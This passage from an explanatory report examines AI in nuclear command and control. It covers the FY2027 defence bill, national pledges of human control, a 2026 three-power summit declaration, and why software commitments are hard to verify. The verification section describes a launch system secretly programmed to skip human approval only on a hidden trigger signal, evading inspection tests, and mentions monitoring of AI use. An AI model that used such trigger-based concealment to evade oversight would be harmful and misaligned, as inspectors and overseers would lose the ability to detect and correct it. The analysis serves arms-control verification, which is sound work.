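In November 2026, negotiations over the act continued, and it was still undecided whether the rules would become law. The House had passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked a vote to begin debate because of the Iran war and the size of the budget, so the delay is weak evidence of how much support the AI rules had.

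The House bill has its own programme for reporting AI incidents, so that part of the Senate text is the most likely to survive. The requirements for human control may be harder to keep. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid.

### What governments have promised since 2025

Several governments restated their nuclear promises around the 2026 review of the Nonproliferation Treaty. In its May 2026 report, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The 2022 promise covered only actions "critical" to these steps, so the new wording is at least as broad. It should rule out a system that assesses a missile warning and reports to the president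 without human involvement. But it does not specify how much the human must know, so an officer who merely forwards the software's assessment might be enough.

Russia reported that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. This wording leaves Russia free to decide which steps to automate. France repeated the promise it made jointly with the United States and Britain in 2022. China had said in a November 2025 white paper that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons must be under human control, but a person can bear that responsibility for a launch without having examined the warning that led to it. In February 2026 India promised that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

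These statements make it more embarrassing for a government to openly hand over the launch decision to AI, but none gives other countries a way to check whether it has done so. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association had found no talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

United Nations General Assembly resolution 80/23, from the session that began in September 2025, concerns AI in nuclear command and control. Like other Assembly resolutions on disarmament, it is a recommendation and does not bind the nuclear powers, however they voted.

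Conventional weapons are negotiated separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for years and have a review conference in late 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. The United States opposes a ban, and Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, so strict limits are unlikely there.

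On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It states that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) and *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) both list the declaration's four subjects as nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials.

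As reported, the declaration contains no commitment on AI. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, says the leaders also pledged to cooperate on AI, but this matches neither list and may refer to something said at the summit. The three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could eventually cover software. However, they set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and President Putin said the statement would not force anyone to comply.

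### Why software promises are hard to check

Inspectors cannot count software the way they could count the American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons limited by the New START treaty until it expired in February 2026. A technician can copy a program in minutes and run it on a computer that looks the same as before.

Suppose two countries agree that an officer must approve every nuclear launch order before the computers transmit it. Inspectors visit a command centre and watch an officer do this in an exercise. The next day, a technician changes one setting so that the system no longer requires approval, but the building, staff and screens look the same as before.

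The inspectors could ask for the code and record its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, then compare it on later visits to see whether anyone had changed the program. But they would also need to know that the computer runs the program they examined and that no second computer can send the same orders. Few governments would let a rival study their launch software, since the rival might find a way to disable it. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic work on national security, raised a similar worry about any AI talks between the United States and China, warning negotiators to consider what they would get in return for the information they shared.

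Testing the system from outside can miss cases in which it would skip approval. If inspectors ran 1,000 simulated crises and the system waited for approval every time, they could be 95% confident that it skips approval in fewer than about 0.3% of such crises (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), assuming the simulations resemble real crises. But a government that wanted to cheat could program the system to skip approval only after a particular signal that the inspectors would never send.

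Even an honest inspection could confirm only that a person presses the button, not whether the officer thinks about the decision or has learned to approve whatever the software recommends. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, made a similar point in a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said the question was how far AI would affect human decisions, even with a person in the loop.

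Physical arrangements are easier to verify than a promise of human control, though an agreement on them would cover less. Inspectors can see that no cable runs from a computer to a launcher, or that two people must turn keys set far apart. A government could add a cable after the inspectors leave, but it would have to do so at every launcher, and more people would know, making the violation easier to detect.

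Checks within a country can go further, because its auditors can have security clearances and examine the code and records without helping an enemy. Claude Gov's monitor produced risk scores that Anthropic could not read, but an independent office inside the government could have reviewed the flagged prompts for prohibited uses. The records in the Senate draft would allow similar checks on weapons. Congress could use these checks to find out whether the Pentagon was following its own rules, though they would not satisfy a foreign rival.
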